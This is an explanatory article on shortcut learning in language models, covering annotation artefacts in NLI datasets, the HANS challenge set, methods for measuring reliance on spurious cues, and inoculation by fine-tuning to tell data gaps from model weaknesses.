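# Training language models out of known shortcuts: counterfactual data, filtering and debiased losses

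## What a shortcut is and why language models learn it

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a model's training data but not in general. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested BERT, a Google language model then among the best at judging whether one sentence implies another, on a thousand pairs of this form. BERT classified practically all of them as implications. Every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, and in BERT's training data that kind of overlap usually meant that the first sentence implied the second.

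In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if neither holds. Researchers use NLI as a benchmark because a system that understands the two sentences needs little else to succeed at it.

The correct label for the doctor-and-actor pair depends on who paid whom. A feature like this, whose relation to the label holds wherever the task appears, is a robust feature. Word overlap is not robust, but it gives the same answer as the robust feature on most training examples. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model gets this right whether it works out the roles or only matches the words.

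For the same reason, ordinary testing misses shortcuts. Developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so a cue that works in the first also works in the second. Testing on such a split is called in-distribution testing. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different source or construction, where the cue no longer predicts the label or the domain differs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but could only guess when the shapes moved to other corners. Nothing in the training images indicated that shape, rather than location, was the intended feature.

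### How the cue gets into the data

BERT had learned the task from MultiNLI (MNLI), a set with 392,702 training pairs. To build it, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*) took premises from existing texts such as government reports, fiction and telephone transcripts, and hired crowdworkers to write the hypotheses. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The method follows that of the earlier Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), whose premises are image captions.

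People who write many sentences for pay fall into routines, which leave patterns in the data. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) report many of these patterns. Workers often produced a true sentence by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", a false sentence by using "nobody" or "never", and an uncertain one by adding a cause or a purpose. Some of this probably came from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines illustrated entailment with a sentence about animals outdoors, and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in the finished data.

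Gururangan and colleagues call these traces annotation artefacts. A simple text classifier that saw only the hypothesis, without the premise, could use them to pick the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI. Always guessing the most common label would have scored around 35%.

Better instructions did not easily remove the problem. Writers for the Chinese dataset *OCNLI* (2020) were each asked for three sentences per label instead of one, in the hope of pushing them past the easiest idea, but the hypotheses revealed more about the label than before. Dropping the writing step did not help either. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compared human-written hypotheses with automatic alternatives and found that the human-written ones still made better training data.

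Word overlap became a shortcut in the same way. The quickest way to write something definitely true is to delete part of the premise. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, and MNLI showed a similar trend. Since the three labels are about equally common, an SNLI hypothesis that uses only words from its premise is an entailment more than 95% of the time.

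### Three overlap heuristics and their support in MNLI

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen split the overlap cue into three heuristics, rules of thumb that a model might follow instead of doing inference. They then counted the MNLI training pairs that fit each heuristic and the pairs that contradict it.

| Heuristic | The premise entails any hypothesis that... | A pair on which it fails | MNLI pairs in support | MNLI pairs against |
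|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

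Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap, so the counts in the upper rows include those in the rows below.

The 261 exceptions are also weaker evidence against the overlap shortcut than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify these correctly by learning a second shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, and still rely on overlap everywhere else. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in 3,000 of the training set, from which the model could learn that word order matters.

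### Why training settles on the cue

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, averaged over the examples. If a model gets 128 of 392,702 pairs wrong, those errors add very little to the average loss.

The scarcity of exceptions does not explain everything, though. A model that worked out who did what to whom would get those 128 pairs right as well, and so reach a lower loss. Part of the answer is that networks tend to find simple rules first. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. With N training examples, a rule p costs

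L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's errors cost. A shortcut has a small L and a larger D, and the robust rule has the reverse. It follows that the shortcut is cheaper until N passes

(L_robust − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_robust).

When few examples break the cue, the denominator is small, so the crossover value is large. Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of coloured handwritten digits, but not on text, and found that the networks changed from one rule to another much as the formula predicts.

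Which features are simple for a language model depends on what it has already learned. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarizes earlier work by Lovering and colleagues, in which two factors predict how much a feature influences a model's decisions: how easily the model can extract it after pre-training, and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contains. A model can easily extract which words occur in a sentence. BERT could probably extract grammatical roles too, since it did well on other tests of syntax, but little in MNLI connected those roles to the label.

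A model can rely on a shortcut even when a robust feature fits every training example perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed this with a linear classifier and 1,000 artificial examples. Of the 300 input numbers, one always gave the label, one was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The shortcut was on a scale ten times larger, so a small weight on it had a large effect on the prediction. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below 40%, worse than chance, on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

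The reason is that when several solutions separate the classes perfectly, gradient training with cross-entropy drifts towards the one with the smallest weights that still classifies every example correctly by a fixed margin. Here that meant using the shortcut for the majority and memorising the exceptions through their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the exceptions are few, the shortcut's scale is large enough and there are enough noise dimensions to memorise them. They saw the same pattern in neural networks. A training loss near zero therefore does not show that a model uses the robust feature.

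Having few exceptions to a shortcut in the training data can sometimes help a model learn the true rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained very small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even, with the parity of the largest number as the shortcut. When the shortcut agreed with the answer in half the training examples, none of 30 two-layer models with two attention heads learned the true rule. When it agreed in 90%, 23 of 30 did. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a model gets the examples that fit the shortcut right, those examples stop producing gradients and the exceptions dominate the updates. In one-layer models with a single head, the effect reversed, and imbalance kept the models relying on the shortcut. Arithmetic on five numbers is far from language, but the result is a reason not to assume that a balanced dataset is always the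 best solution.

### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether NLI models follow the three heuristics. HANS is a challenge set, a set of test examples on which a model that relies on a given shortcut must fail. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. For example, a template where the rule fails has the premise "The N1 P the N2 V" and the hypothesis "The N2 V", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". HANS contains 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, or 30,000 in total.

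HANS is also designed to rule out other explanations for a failure. Any noun in its core vocabulary can plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it is implausible. Templates that depend on a particular verb's grammar use only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in many of these pairs. Guessing therefore gives 50% accuracy.

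Four models were trained on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, SPINN uses a parse tree, and BERT was pre-trained on a large body of text. The scores below are percentages for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent, in that order.

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, heuristic right | HANS, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
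| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

Scores this far below 50% show that the model is following the cue, which makes it wrong nearly every time the cue misleads. A model that couldn't understand the sentences would still be right about half the time. BERT's failures were uneven. It recognised about half the time that a clause after "if" or "unless" need not be true, but it scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

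The sentences are somewhat hard for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy on a sample, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on both labels (75% on entailment, 77% on non-entailment), so difficulty alone does not explain why the models' errors fall mostly on one label.

These figures are now dated, and even for BERT they can vary widely between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of its final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the misleading lexical-overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. The 16% in the table is the result of one run, and a 20-point improvement after a repair could also be due to chance if it is measured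 on a single run.

The basic finding has held up for BERT, an older model. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training averaged about 10%, 1% and 5% on the three misleading categories over three runs. These results don't measure how current large language models perform, which needs separate tests.

### Where to intervene, and what can go wrong

A developer who has identified the cue can add examples where it predicts the wrong label, such as pairs with full word overlap and no entailment. The developer can also remove examples where the cue predicts the right label, so that overlap predicts the label less well in the remaining data. A third option is to leave the data alone and change the loss, so that the model gains little from pairs that can be labeled correctly from the cue alone.

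Any of these methods can raise a model's score on HANS yet fail on new wordings. The model may learn to handle swapped subjects and objects in the sentence patterns it trained on but still rely on word overlap in patterns it has not seen.

The other risk is that the model starts relying on another cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing the word "no" leaves the word mostly in entailed and neutral pairs, so it becomes a clue that a pair is not a contradiction. Something similar seems to have happened when McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added HANS-like examples to BERT's training data. In one run, the added examples included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, and BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%.

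## Naming the shortcut and measuring reliance on it

To judge a repair, a developer needs to know how strongly the model relied on the shortcut beforehand. That requires a definition of the cue that a program can check, such as "every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise". The developer then takes four steps:

1. Count how often the cue agrees and disagrees with the label.
2. Train a classifier on the cue alone, or on part of the input, and see how far it gets.
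3. Change the cue while keeping the content fixed, and record how often the answer changes.
4. Score the examples where the cue helps separately from those where it misleads.

### Measuring the cue in the data

Of the 2,419 MNLI training pairs with full word overlap, 2,158 are entailments. The odds of entailment are about 8 to 1 with full overlap and about 1 to 2 without it, an odds ratio of roughly 17. A ratio of 1 would mean the overlap carries no information about the label.

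A high odds ratio does not prove that a model uses the cue. *UNMASK* tests for shortcuts in BERT and its better-trained successor, RoBERTa. One cue for contradiction, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had an odds ratio of 10, yet neither model relied on it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in agents that learn by reinforcement when to search the web or run code. An agent trained with a search-related tag planted in factual questions made many needless searches on maths problems containing the tag. A code-related tag planted equally often in maths problems had almost no such effect on factual questions.

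A classifier trained on part of the input, such as the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues, can reveal cues that nobody has named. Word overlap involves both sentences, so a classifier testing for it would instead use a few numeric features, such as the share of hypothesis words found in the premise. Some training methods reuse this kind of classifier as a bias-only model.

A model can rely on a cue even when a rule based on that cue scores barely above chance. On MNLI, a rule that answers "entailment" for pairs with full word overlap and guesses on all other pairs would beat pure guessing by only about a third of a percentage point, because so few pairs have full overlap. BERT still followed the cue almost every time on HANS.

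### Changing the cue and counting changed answers

To test the model itself, *UNMASK* uses GPT-4o to rewrite examples so that the cue disappears but the correct label stays the same. A program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the label. *UNMASK* measures reliance as the average drop in the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue. Of ten cues with a strong statistical link to an MNLI label, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six.

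In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, six did not keep the correct label. A rewrite can also change other properties of the text, and when several cues occur in the same example, the method removes them together. The measured fall is therefore an upper limit on the effect of any single cue.

Many audits of large language models record only the flip rate, the share of answers that change after an edit to the input. But a model that samples its answers also changes some of them when the input stays the same. *Instability Floors* (2026) measured this by running a clinical agent ten times on each of sixteen invented patient cases. The agent's action differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs with identical input. Across six models, this baseline rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

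Comparing the flip rate with the floor is necessary but can miss a real effect. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability p when the cue is present and q when it is absent. Two runs, one with the cue and one without, disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Two runs under the same condition disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which average to

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

The difference between the two expressions is (p − q)². If the cue raises the chance of "yes" from 5% to 15%, the flip rate is 18.5% against a floor of 17.5%, so a ten-point effect puts the flip rate only one point above the floor. A better test is to count the changes in each direction, since noise alone would produce about as many from "no" to "yes" as from "yes" to "no".

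### Separating helpful and misleading cases

Average accuracy can hide a complete failure. Take a test set of 1,000 examples, with a cue that points to the right label in 900 and the wrong one in 100:

| Model | Cue helps (900) | Cue misleads (100) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the shortcut | 95% | 10% | 86.5% |
| Ignores the shortcut | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Anyone choosing by the average would pick the model that uses the shortcut. If the cue helped in only half the cases, that model's average would fall to 52.5%, while the other model would still score 85%.

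A gap between the groups could also arise because the misleading examples are harder. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, reduce this problem by comparing texts with the same label. For a task with positive and negative labels, their measure is

Bias@C = (A₊,with − A₊,without) − (A₋,with − A₋,without),

where A is accuracy on positive or negative texts, with or without the concept C. If mentioning the concept makes all texts equally harder to classify, the two differences cancel. If the model treats the concept as a sign of a positive review, accuracy rises on positive texts and falls on negative ones, so the measure is above zero.

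The cue can be a subject rather than a word. Most IMDB film reviews that mention music are positive. After training on the ordinary dataset, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had a Bias@C of 12.07 points for music, compared with 2.51 for comedy.

### Planted shortcuts in models from BERT to Llama 3

Larger models also learn shortcuts. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted seven kinds of cue in Yelp restaurant reviews, beer reviews, and short texts labeled by emotion. The cues fall into three classes: the occurrence of certain words, writing style, and the concepts a text discusses.

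The simplest cue was the word "honestly", which was added to none of the one-star Yelp reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all the five-star reviews. One test set kept this pattern and another reversed it. Other cues were less obvious. Each review could begin by naming the country or city where its author wrote it. The place names differed between training and testing, so a model had to learn the category rather than memorise the names. For the style cues, Llama 2 70B rewrote texts in formal or casual language, or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway. In the beer data, the task was to predict the palate rating, and the cue came from an added review of aroma or appearance.

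The table shows how much macro F1, a score out of 100 that weights all classes equally, drops from the normal test set to the reversed one.

| Cue (dataset) | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" (Yelp) | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Synonyms of "honestly" (Yelp) | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| Country or city (Yelp) | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Formal or casual (Yelp) | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
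| Shakespeare or Hemingway (emotions) | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Aroma or appearance mentioned (beer) | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Opinion of aroma (beer) | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

The Llama models' scores usually dropped less than BERT's, but larger or newer models were not consistently more robust. Llama 3 8B was barely affected by place names but dropped more than BERT when the cue was formality. Llama 2 13B's 56.2-point drop was not statistically significant, so it may be due more to unstable training than to the model's size.

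Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each model on data with a strong planted cue. Their results therefore show which shortcuts these models can learn, but not how often models in use have learned them. When the researchers weakened the cue in the training data, the drops generally shrank.

### Clinical notes

In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They asked models to classify a patient's drug use as current, past or none/unknown from the social history in hospital notes. When a note documented no drug use, Llama 3.1 70B, prompted zero-shot (with instructions but no examples), wrongly reported current or past use 66.2% of the time if the note documented drinking and 28.8% of the time if it didn't.

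Deleting the mentions of alcohol lowered the error rate in the drinkers' notes from 66.2% to 55.2%, which accounts for 11 points of the 37-point gap between the two groups. Other features of the notes may explain the rest. Smoking, for instance, was also associated with more false reports of drug use (61.1% against 29.8%). Comparing the two groups alone would therefore have overstated the effect of the mentions of alcohol.

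Fine-tuning on similar notes lowered the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's error rate in the drinkers' notes from 73.1% to 32.4%, still above the 12.2% in notes without drinking.

In a follow-up, *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 16 diseases for which they judged gender irrelevant to the diagnosis. They changed a single gender word in each case and left the clinical evidence the same. The model changed its answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, with the highest rate for hypertension.

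### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

A shortcut can also be grammatical. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied syntactic templates, recurring sequences of parts of speech. If questions about geography usually have one template, a model may learn to associate that template with geography. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template.

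To test this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 factual statements, giving each type of fact its own template. The templates used neutral wording, so that a phrase like "is located in" could not give away the subject. They then tested the models on facts placed in the template of another subject:

| Model | Usual template | Another subject's template |
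|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 93% | 42% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 92% | 51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94% | 40% |

Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the usual template barely changed accuracy, which stayed between 90% and 93%. Random words in the same grammatical pattern lowered it to between 13% and 24%. The models' answers therefore depended on the words as well as the grammar, and the Paris example is an extreme case.

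The evidence for models already in use is weaker. Shaib and colleagues put sentiment questions into templates from a public instruction-tuning dataset. They treated the questions the model answered correctly with the original wording as the familiar subject, and those it got wrong as the unfamiliar one. When they replaced some of the words with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% on the first group and 36% on the second. But a prompt that has already failed is likely to fail again after a small change, so some of this gap comes from how they sorted the questions. They also call their GPT-4o results speculative, because they could not confirm that the model was trained on this dataset.

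### Measurements on newer models

*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 instruction-tuned models with pairs of cases that differed in one cue. In finance, 22.6% of decisions changed with the credentials of the person giving the advice and 20.4% with the framing. Credentials can be relevant to a decision, so not every change they cause is an error. Changing demographic details altered at most 4.7% of decisions in any field. The paper sets its noise level at 5% and concludes that protections against demographic bias are broadly effective, but by the arithmetic above, a flip rate within the noise cannot establish that.

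A smaller test in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with misleading framing, such as an appeal to authority. GLM-5.3 took the shortcut in 5 of 50 cases (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 21.4%) and DeepSeek V4 Flash in none. In all five cases the cue pointed to the correct answer, so scoring the answers alone would have missed the shortcut.

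### Finding shortcut words automatically

Apart from training a classifier on part of the input, these measurements require someone to suspect a cue first. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, search for suspicious words in three stages:

1. Rank words by how much attention BERT gives them when it classifies a text, with a penalty for rare words. This is a form of attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to a prediction.
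2. Compare the rankings on two datasets for the same task. "Great" should matter for both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" only for films.
3. Replace each remaining word with synonyms and keep those where accuracy changes most. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

Three crowdworkers then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of the sentences containing it. If it did not, the word counted as a real shortcut. The table shows the share of real shortcuts among the top 50 words after each stage.

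| Dataset | Attention | Dataset comparison | Synonym replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon Kitchen | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect score for kitchen products came largely from brand names such as Pyrex and Cuisinart. For films, 34 of the 50 words were false alarms even after the last stage. Words like "delicious" are a common problem. They express a real opinion about food but rarely appear in film reviews, so the comparison can mistake them for shortcuts.

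The comparison can also miss real shortcuts. *UNMASK* points out that it assumes at least one dataset lacks the cue, which is rarely true when both were collected the same way. For example, crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in both SNLI and MNLI, so both datasets reflect crowdworkers' writing habits. A search for single words would also miss sentence length and word overlap.

*UNMASK* instead uses a language model to propose patterns as short programs, which can count words or compare two sentences. On MNLI, this recovered the known overlap and negation cues. On two film review datasets, the statistical filter still raised false alarms. It passed ten words for each dataset, and thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough for the editing test, which confirmed none of them as shortcuts. Most were ordinary sentiment words, which predict the label because they express the opinion the model has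 to classify. The method still cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style when nobody can write them as a fixed rule over the text.

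## Finding out whether the data or the model is at fault

A model can fail a challenge set because its training data contains too few examples that break the shortcut, or because it cannot learn the robust feature from any data. More such examples might help BERT, but the Decomposable Attention model could not learn to work out who did what to whom from any training set, because it ignores word order.

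In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed finding out whether the data or the model is at fault by training the model a little further on a few challenge examples and seeing what changes. The method is called inoculation because the examples are like a small dose of a pathogen. Inoculation prompting, a later technique for chat models, is a different method.

### The procedure and its three outcomes

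1. Train the model on the original dataset, then measure its accuracy on the original test set and on the challenge test set. The difference is the performance gap.
2. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples that are not in the challenge test set.
3. Stop when accuracy on the original development set, which is held-out data for tuning, has not improved for five passes through the examples. Using the original data for this saves challenge examples and guards against the model forgetting its first task.
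4. Measure accuracy on both test sets again.

If O is accuracy on the original test set and C is accuracy on the challenge set, the share of the gap that closes is

(C_after − C_before) / (O_before − C_before).

The denominator uses the original accuracy from before the extra training. Otherwise, a model that simply got worse at its first task would seem to have closed part of the gap.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. If the gap closes and original accuracy holds, the model was able to learn the pattern, but the original data lacked variety. If neither accuracy changes, the model cannot adapt to the challenge examples, which suggests a weakness in the model. If original accuracy falls, the challenge set conflicts with the original data, perhaps because it has a different mix of labels or annotation artefacts of its own. Results can also fall between these cases.

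### The NLI stress tests

Five of the six challenge sets in the experiment came from a 2018 paper by Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. The researchers sorted 100 errors of a strong MNLI model by likely cause. Misleading word overlap accounted for 29% and negation words for 13%, while 26% had no obvious cause. They then automatically generated test pairs for six types of error. The table shows the accuracy of the same model, a recurrent network that scored 74.2% on ordinary MNLI pairs.

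| Stress test | Construction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47.2% |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 39.5% |
| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" to the premise five times | 48.2% |
| Spelling errors | Swap or replace a letter in one word | 51.1% |
| Numerical reasoning | Change a number, or add "more than" or "less than", in sentences from algebra problems | 21.2% |
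| Antonyms | Replace a word with its opposite | 15.1% |

The first three tests use tautologies, statements that are always true. Adding one to either sentence cannot change the correct label. When Naik and colleagues had annotators label samples, their labels matched the intended ones for 91% of the word-overlap pairs and 85% of the length-mismatch pairs.

The names of the word-overlap and negation tests are a little misleading. Both tests add words that make the hypothesis less similar to the premise, and models tended to respond by answering "neutral". For a simple recurrent model, wrong "neutral" answers made up 38.5% of errors on ordinary MNLI pairs and 83.2% on the word-overlap test. The negation test also increased wrong "neutral" answers but not wrong "contradiction" answers, even though "not" is a known cue for contradiction.

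### Results on the stress tests and SQuAD

Liu and colleagues tested ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model, leaving out the antonym set because all its pairs have the same label. The word overlap and negation tests produced the first outcome. Both models closed nearly the whole gap. ESIM closed over 90% of the gap on each test with only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the MNLI training set, and its original accuracy stayed high.

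Accuracy on the spelling-error and length-mismatch tests barely changed, and original accuracy stayed the same. A version of ESIM that also reads individual characters did no better on misspellings, so the problem was not just that the model treated misspelt words as unknown. The length-mismatch result is weaker evidence of a flaw in the model, at least for ESIM, whose accuracy on that test was only 2.5% below its original accuracy to begin with.

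On numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the entire gap with 100 examples and the Decomposable Attention model with 750, but both lost substantial accuracy on MNLI.

The sixth challenge set was Adversarial SQuAD. SQuAD contains over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and a model answers each one by selecting words from the passage. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added to the passages a distractor, a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. For a question about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the distractor mentions a made-up quarterback in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The average F1 score, which measures how many words the given answer shares with the correct one, fell from 75% to 36% across sixteen models.

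BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model, closed over 60% of this gap after fine-tuning on 400 examples, but its score on ordinary SQuAD fell by about 7%. A second model, QANet, showed the same pattern.

### Why a closed gap does not prove understanding

It would be surprising if ESIM had learned arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs. Liu and colleagues found that three rules, applied in order, give the right label for 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs in the numerical set, or 82%:

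1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
2. If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of the remaining 3,697 pairs.

None of the rules involves comparing two numbers. The rules may also explain the loss of accuracy on MNLI. Most MNLI pairs contain neither phrase, so a model that applied the first rule would label most of them as contradictions.

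Adversarial SQuAD has a similar flaw, because the distractor is always the last sentence. A model can improve by ignoring that sentence, which would also hurt it on ordinary passages where the answer comes last. Jia and Liang saw this when they retrained a model. A blog summary of their paper, also titled *Adversarial examples for evaluating reading comprehension systems* (2017), reports that retraining raised the model's score from 34.8% to 70.4%. But when the distractor moved to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model did almost as badly as the original. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) removes the position cue by inserting distractors at random places in the training passages, which keeps the distribution of answer positions about the same as before.

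Even with a very large number of examples, a model can learn to handle only one phrase. Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to a copy of every MNLI training pair and retrained their simple recurrent model on both the original and altered pairs. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its 70.2% on ordinary pairs. When the test used the tautology "green is not red" instead, the retrained model scored 49.0%.

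Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, turned this kind of check into a method. They fine-tuned BERT on one kind of challenge example and tested it on another kind that requires the same inference. One of their two subjects was dative alternation, as in "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". Before the extra training, BERT labeled 99.9% of the entailed pairs correctly but only 2.3% of the contradictions, much as it does on HANS. Training on up to 4,000 examples raised its accuracy on contradictions to about 90% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by about 2%.

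The improvement carried over well to verbs that were not in the fine-tuning examples, but less well from simple sentences to complex ones. BERT did better on complex sentences if it had trained on sentences of that kind.

Rozen and colleagues also tested whether BERT could learn to compare numbers. It seemed to master this after about 10,000 examples, which by Liu and colleagues' criteria would mean that MNLI had lacked variety. Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, using the same sentence templates. Accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. They suggest that BERT had mostly memorised pairs of numbers, and conclude that the weakness lies in the model.

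The second conclusion is harder to establish than the first. Twenty different numbers are not many to learn a general rule from, and BERT scored almost perfectly after training on 100,000 examples with numbers from 2 to 999. But the test numbers came from the same range, so this result doesn't show that BERT had learned the rule either.

### The effect of the learning rate and the model

Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, found that a fall in original accuracy can result from how the fine-tuning is done as well as from a flawed challenge set. They generated eight challenge sets about logic and monotonicity, which concerns how replacing a word with a more general or more specific one affects an inference. For example, "All dogs danced" entails "All poodles danced" but not "All mammals danced".

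For each number of examples k, from 50 to 3,000, they fine-tuned the model with several learning rates and other settings. They then kept the version M with the highest average score,

½ (S_challenge(M) + S_original(M)).

They call this lossless inoculation. Liu and colleagues instead reported the best challenge score across learning rates, which favours the challenge set. The table shows average accuracy after fine-tuning, with the change in MNLI accuracy in the last column.

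| Model | Logic | Monotonicity | MNLI | Change on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0% | 97.8% | 83.7% | −1.3 |
| ESIM | 86.4% | 96.5% | 72.0% | −5.9 |
| Decomposable Attention | 71.7% | 93.5% | 66.1% | −6.7 |

BERT had scored only 47.3% on logic and 62.8% on monotonicity beforehand, so it learned a great deal while forgetting little of its original task. Models in other settings often forgot much of theirs. The Decomposable Attention model could not learn to reason about comparisons such as "John is taller than Gordon". This failure is expected because the model ignores word order, so there is an independent reason to think the model is at fault.

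The people and places in the logic test sentences did not appear in the fine-tuning examples, so BERT had not simply memorised names. But the test sentences came from the same templates as the fine-tuning examples, and Richardson and colleagues leave open how far the learning extends beyond those templates.

### Later uses on tables and question answering

In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) applied inoculation to a form of NLI in which the premise is a table of facts from Wikipedia. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 100, 200 and 300 examples from two challenge sets. One contains edited hypotheses, such as one that gives an album's length as 56 minutes instead of 46, and the other contains edited tables that contradict real-world facts.

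With 100 edited hypotheses, accuracy on pairs where the edit changed the label rose from 51.5% to 57.9%, but accuracy on the standard test set fell from 74.9% to 67.4%. With 100 edited tables, the first accuracy rose from 44.0% to 50.4% and the second fell from 74.9% to 69.7%. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the model depends on artefacts in the original data that no longer predict the label in the edited examples.

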